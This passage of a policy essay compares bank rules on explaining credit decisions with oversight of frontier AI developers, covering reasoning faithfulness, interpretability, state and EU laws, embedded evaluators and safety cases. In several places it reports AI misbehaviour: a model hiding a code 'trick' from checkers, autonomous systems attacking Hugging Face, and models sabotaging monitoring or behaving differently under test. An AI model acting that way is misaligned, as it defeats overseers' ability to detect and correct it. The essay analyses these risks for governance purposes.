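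Davies and Bearman report that the range of tasks Astra can complete without writing any reasoning has grown greatly, a change that may matter more to lenders. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, recommends treating visible reasoning as a scratchpad rather than a narrative. On that view, it is most informative when a task is too hard to do without it. A current model could probably decide a car loan with a few relevant facts at once, then write reasoning that played no part in the decision. Visible reasoning may therefore become less reliable for routine credit decisions as models improve, even if it remains useful for catching an AI agent carrying out a complicated cyberattack.

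Banks may not be able to examine the reasoning anyway. Developers have reason to keep the raw text private, since competitors could train their own models on it. Davies and Bearman want developers to share it with qualified outsiders such as independent evaluators, governments and accredited researchers. A bank examiner might qualify, but a bank that buys access to a model probably would not.

### Tracing the computation inside the model

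Interpretability researchers try to avoid relying on the LLM's own account by studying the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. In one method, a researcher runs the LLM on two versions of the woman's file that differ only in card use, then copies some of the internal numbers from the low-use run into the high-use run. If the refusal turns into an approval, the copied numbers carried the effect of card use. The 2026 paper on hint tests used a related technique, causal mediation analysis, and found that a hint could change the answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint.

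Other tools translate a model's internal numbers into words. According to a Substack post by akulakov, Anthropic used one on Claude Mythos Preview while the model was writing code that included a useless variable. The tool's output described a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics", but the model's visible reasoning did not mention any such trick.

Such methods could find problems that an input-change test misses. A tester who edits facts one at a time has to guess which ones to edit, and may not think of the applicant's first name. A tool could show that the LLM was estimating her ethnicity from her name and that this estimate affected the refusal, which is a serious problem that the LLM would be unlikely to mention in any explanation.

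These methods are still far from producing a reason that a lender could certify. The bank would need access to the model's internal numbers, which the vendors of the leading LLMs do not provide. A translation of those numbers into words is itself a generated explanation, and someone would have to test whether it is faithful. Tracing a single decision can also turn up many partial influences, which the bank would have to group into factors and rank against a reference applicant, as it does with SHAP values. For now, rerunning the application with lower card use comes closer to what Regulation B requires, and a bank can do it without the vendor's help.

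### Loan officers rationalize too

A bank might object that nobody tests its loan officers this way. Psychologists have long found that people confidently explain their choices with reasons that had little to do with how they chose. An officer who disliked the woman may sincerely believe that her income was the problem.

As written, American law requires specific and accurate reasons whether a loan officer or an LLM made the decision. The Massachusetts case against Earnest, for example, concerned guesses by employees. Regulation B has no exception for someone who sincerely believes the inaccurate reasons they give. European law is stricter about machines, because the GDPR's right to an explanation does not cover a loan officer's decisions.

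Enforcement is limited because an examiner can't have an officer decide the same case again without remembering the first time, or with one fact changed. The examiner has to rely on the officer's notes and on comparisons with similar applicants, so in practice the law tolerates a good deal of rationalization that it doesn't officially allow.

That tolerance exists because a human's explanation is hard to check, and an LLM's is much easier. As long as the vendor still offers that version of the model, the bank can rerun a refused application a hundred times in an afternoon, and no run affects the others. If a quick test would have shown that income made no difference, it is hard to see why an examiner should accept "insufficient income" just because a human might have made the same mistake.

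Scale also weakens the comparison. Suppose a bank has 500 loan officers, and one of them wrongly gives income as the reason whenever they refuse a self-employed applicant. The mistake affects a few of that officer's customers, and a colleague may notice it. If a single LLM replaces all 500 officers and makes the same mistake, every self-employed applicant the bank refuses gets the wrong reason, and the letters will look reliable because they are consistent.

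The objection does succeed against anyone who demands perfect explanations from an LLM. A good LLM may already give the true reason more often than a tired loan officer does, and a bank could test this by having officers decide invented applications that differ in one fact. But even a favorable result would not justify mailing the LLM's explanation unchecked. The bank would do better to use the explanation to choose which facts to change, rerun the application with those changes, and take the reasons for the notice from the results.

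## What the financial regimes suggest for frontier AI

A bank that wants to know why its LLM refused a car loan can rerun the application with lower credit card use and get a usable answer. The company that built the LLM has a broader problem, because its customers also use it to write letters, fix software and plan experiments. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, also have to consider harms far larger than a wrong refusal, such as cyberattacks or losing control of the models. Only some of what financial supervisors ask for would carry over to these companies.

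### What frontier laws ask developers to explain

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. With each new frontier model, they must also summarize their risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. They may redact trade secrets and security details but must describe and justify the redactions. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks.

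New York's amended RAISE Act closely follows California's law and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. New York has also put its AI oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers.

The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it is based on binding duties in the AI Act. A developer that signs the code gives the EU's AI Office a report on each model that could pose systemic risks. The report has to explain why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that justification would fail.

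| Rule | What the developer explains | Main readers | What it covers about individual outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | How the model should behave, and why its systemic risks are acceptable | AI Office | After a serious incident, the outputs that led to it and what contributed to them |
| SB 53 | How the developer manages catastrophic risks, and what its assessments found | The public, with incident reports going to the state | A short description of a critical safety incident |
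| RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | The public and the state | Much the same as in California |

These texts are about risks and safeguards, and none of them entitles an ordinary person to ask a developer why its model gave a particular answer. The EU code comes closest to requiring an explanation of an output. It requires incident reports to include a root-cause analysis that covers the inputs and any safeguards that failed, but only after somebody has suffered serious harm.

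No regulator has proposed applying the financial duties as a set to frontier developers, so the comparisons below are inferences from the texts.

### Incident reports and refusal letters

Banks owe different explanations to examiners, applicants and financial-crime authorities, and a frontier developer has at least as many audiences. In the summer of 2026, autonomous OpenAI systems attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face's engineers would want to know which machines the systems had reached. A public authority would ask whether the danger was over, and a safety researcher would ask whether OpenAI's training had rewarded this kind of behavior.

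The engineers and the authority mostly need an account of the evidence, like the narrative in a suspicious activity report (SAR). An investigator can check such an account against server logs without understanding why the model started the attack. California also asks the developer to state why an incident qualifies as critical, which resembles the "why" in a SAR. Of all the explanations financial firms owe, the SAR narrative seems the easiest to transfer to frontier AI.

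The refusal letter is a poor model for frontier AI developers to follow. A frontier model may produce billions of outputs, and most of them, such as poems, decide nothing about anyone, so there are no principal reasons or cut-off scores to disclose. The duty to explain a decision makes more sense for the lender that used the output to refuse somebody, and credit law already places it there. The developer would give the lender what it needs to test the model, such as continued access to the version used in the decision.

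### When nobody can explain the model

American credit law in effect bars lenders from denying credit using a model they cannot explain. Applied literally to frontier developers, that rule would take every current model off the market. Lenders can go back to a scorecard, but developers have no simple, readable model that can do the same tasks. A narrower rule is more realistic. A developer that says its monitoring catches nearly all sabotage attempts should have to show the tests behind that claim or stop making it, however complicated the model is.

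A developer could comply with the narrower rule, though, by claiming very little. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are already too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove. She adds that no company makes public safety claims covering all the important questions. A regulator would therefore have to specify the claims a developer must support, much as Regulation B requires a notice to contain the principal reasons.

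### Scaling duties when the uses are unknown

SB 53 scales its duties by the developer's size, and the April 2026 guidance for banks does something similar with its $30 billion threshold. Size is easy to measure but a rough guide to harm. In November, the OCC told its examiners to think about consequences and, according to Newsroom America, to tailor each examination to the materiality of the use.

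For a frontier developer, that would mean light checks when a model drafts emails and heavy checks when the same model can change the code that trains its successor. But the Federal Reserve and the other agencies expect a model's development to begin with a clear statement of purpose, and they suggest extra analysis before a bank extends the model to a new use. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot write a usefully detailed statement of purpose, and customers find new uses every day without telling the developer.

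The company does know how its own staff use the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, often long before release. A misaligned model might, for example, tamper with the training of its successor. Scaling by consequence could therefore start with internal uses, which the company can list.

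Bank examiners also review the whole firm on a schedule, not just when it launches a product. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) took that approach with AI developers. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of model releases. The companies approved which non-public facts could appear in the report, though.

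### Evaluators inside the companies

Britain's PRA expects a bank's documentation to let an independent expert replicate a model's results. Nobody outside a frontier AI developer can do this for the developer's models, because rebuilding one would take the company's data, its code and an enormous amount of computing. An independent reviewer therefore has to work inside the company.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He cited banking as a precedent, since supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI then made a similar promise.

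Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see the information and share reasoned conclusions. The six-person team has company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, though it can require some redactions.

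OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks with a handful of models and selected evaluations. They may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

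| | METR at Anthropic | Outside assessors at OpenAI | US bank examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools, much like an employee's | An agreed scope for each organization | All of the bank's affairs, by law |
| Talking to staff | About fifteen interviews in one autumn assessment | Apollo can talk freely only to pre-approved staff | Can question officers under oath |
| Publication | METR publishes, subject to redactions | They publish, subject to redactions and possible delays | Findings on individual banks are confidential |
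| Payment | METR took none for its autumn assessment | Transluce takes none | Banks pay compulsory fees to the OCC |
| Legal power | None | None | Can order changes, impose fines and remove officers |

The table's figure for interviews comes from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), which describes METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on that project over eleven weeks.

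The row on publication is the most surprising. AI evaluators publish much more than bank examiners do but have none of the examiners' power. An examiner can keep findings secret and still get a bank to change, because an order from the OCC is binding even if it is unpublished. An evaluator can only persuade the company or tell the public. Redactions therefore weaken the only leverage an evaluator has, whereas an examiner loses much less by keeping findings secret.

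According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said that a majority of the evidence it found most informative was redacted. METR was at least able to disclose the redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A bank's validator who reached that kind of conclusion would be expected to have enough standing to get the model or its use changed. METR could only publish a blog post and leave Anthropic to decide how to respond.

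OpenAI's terms for outside testers have improved over the past year. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes contract excerpts requiring outside testers to get written approval before publishing. Under the new pilot, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and thinks the assessors are good choices, but concludes that the program falls short of Altman's pledge.

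Two of the remaining restrictions look serious. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Apollo is most worried about these models. Transluce's complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority will have a chance to act on them.

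Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

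### Safety cases and validation files

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough for its next step. The company reviews a model before moving it from research to staff use, and again before release.

Like a safety case, a bank's validation file should give a skeptical reader something specific to challenge. Both are most useful before anyone relies on the model. A validator starts from the model and asks whether its design, assumptions and predictions are good enough for its purpose. Someone writing a safety case starts instead from a claim, such as "this model will not sabotage our monitoring," and collects evidence for it. Starting from a claim suits a general-purpose model better, because one can test a claim about sabotage without listing every use of the model.

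The weakness is in the evidence. A bank can compare predicted defaults with actual ones, and a few hundred loans may reveal a bad model. Catastrophes are too rare for that, and nobody wants to collect the data. Developers can count milder failures instead, but even those take a great many tests. Suppose a model sabotages its monitoring with probability p on each task, and the tasks are independent. The chance of seeing no sabotage in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves reasonably possible:

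p ≈ 3 ÷ n

A developer would need about three million tests with no sabotage to show with 95% confidence that the rate of sabotage is below one in a million. If its models carried out ten million tasks a day, that rate would still allow ten acts of sabotage daily. The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real work, and a model that can tell when it is being tested may not.

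*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) shows how a safety argument might get around this. Apollo will examine whether training gives a model an incentive to subvert its developers' control, whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether subversion has occurred in internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Reassuring answers to all four questions would support one another much better than any number of clean tests would.

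But they are not independent. If a model could plan sabotage without writing anything suspicious, the monitors might miss it both in tests and in internal use, so a wrong answer about detectability would undermine two of the others. Visible reasoning is already an imperfect guide to how models decide. A validator would call detectability a shared assumption, and bank guidance on aggregate risk warns about models that rely on common assumptions. A good safety case should state how much of its argument would still hold if monitoring failed.

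Cotra thinks talk of verification is premature because the field has no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. This seems right for now, because validation files draw on decades of experience with how credit models fail, while safety cases have very little such experience to draw on.

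### Safeguards in place of an explanation

A frontier developer can copy several of the safeguards that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose for models a bank cannot fully explain. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system that can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, much like the circuit breaker in the FSI proposal. Close monitoring and limits on what a model can reach also have direct equivalents at frontier developers.

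The conditions for using these safeguards transfer less well. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues wanted the gap in explainability to be limited, but for a frontier model it covers almost everything, so an exception meant for a few difficult models would become the rule. They also wanted banks to be ready to do without the model at short notice, which gets harder for an AI company as its models write more of its code.

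A bank's circuit breaker responds to something obvious, such as a sudden jump in refusals. A halt order depends on somebody noticing a problem, and a model that hides what it is doing may not produce any such jump. Developers also have no equivalent of the capital floor. If a bank's unexplained model goes wrong, shareholders' money absorbs losses first, but no reserve could cover the worst outcomes that SB 53 addresses.

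Frontier developers should probably not copy one exception in the banking agencies' guidance. Banks generally validate a model before first using it, but the Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept that an urgent business need may justify using it earlier, with closer monitoring or limits. AI companies racing each other could treat nearly every release as urgent.

### Arguments over the banking comparison

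Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

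The point about authority is the strongest of these. Companies could pay for more evaluators, and the protocols for OpenAI's program already cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. But an arrangement that one side can end at will is fundamentally different from an examination, however good the evaluators are. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks more broadly whether the AI industry should regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and is leading the AI race, which its chief executive wants to slow.

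Supporters of voluntary access can reply that in a few months it produced information that no law had. Evaluators are also learning what an examiner would need to ask for, and Congress or a state could later make that access compulsory. Amodei seems to accept that voluntary steps are not enough, since *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes proposed principles for AI legislation.

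Harker's argument that bank examiners already have usable tools for AI doesn't settle this dispute. It concerns how banks use AI, and those tools work because a bank must give examiners access to its records.

Bank supervision also has a worse record than the comparison suggests. In January 2012, JPMorgan's model reviewers approved a new method that roughly halved the estimate of how much a credit trading portfolio in London could lose in a day. The bank's inquiry later found that a spreadsheet behind the model had divided by a sum instead of an average, which understated the market's volatility. The reviewers had approved the model despite knowing that its calculations depended on manual spreadsheets. The portfolio lost about $6.2 billion that year, while dozens of OCC examiners were stationed inside the bank.

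Working inside a firm can also make examiners too comfortable with it. A 2009 report that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned from David Beim, a finance professor, found that its supervisors had been too deferential to banks. Frontier AI evaluators may be at greater risk, because they need the company's goodwill to get any access.

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 suggests that legal power is not enough. The Federal Reserve's review found that the bank had changed an assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits, which made its interest-rate risk look smaller without reducing it. Supervisors had noticed many of the bank's weaknesses and had the authority to force changes, but they were slow to use it, and 31 of their findings were still open when the bank failed.

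These failures are no argument for voluntary arrangements, since a METR report depends even more on the company's willingness to act. But they suggest that a law giving evaluators the powers of bank examiners should also set deadlines for fixing the problems they find. It would also be sensible to let evaluators keep the right to publish. Outsiders learned how JPMorgan's model had gone wrong only after the bank had lost the money, whereas Cotra's approach would let other scientists look for errors like the one in JPMorgan's spreadsheet while a developer could still correct them.
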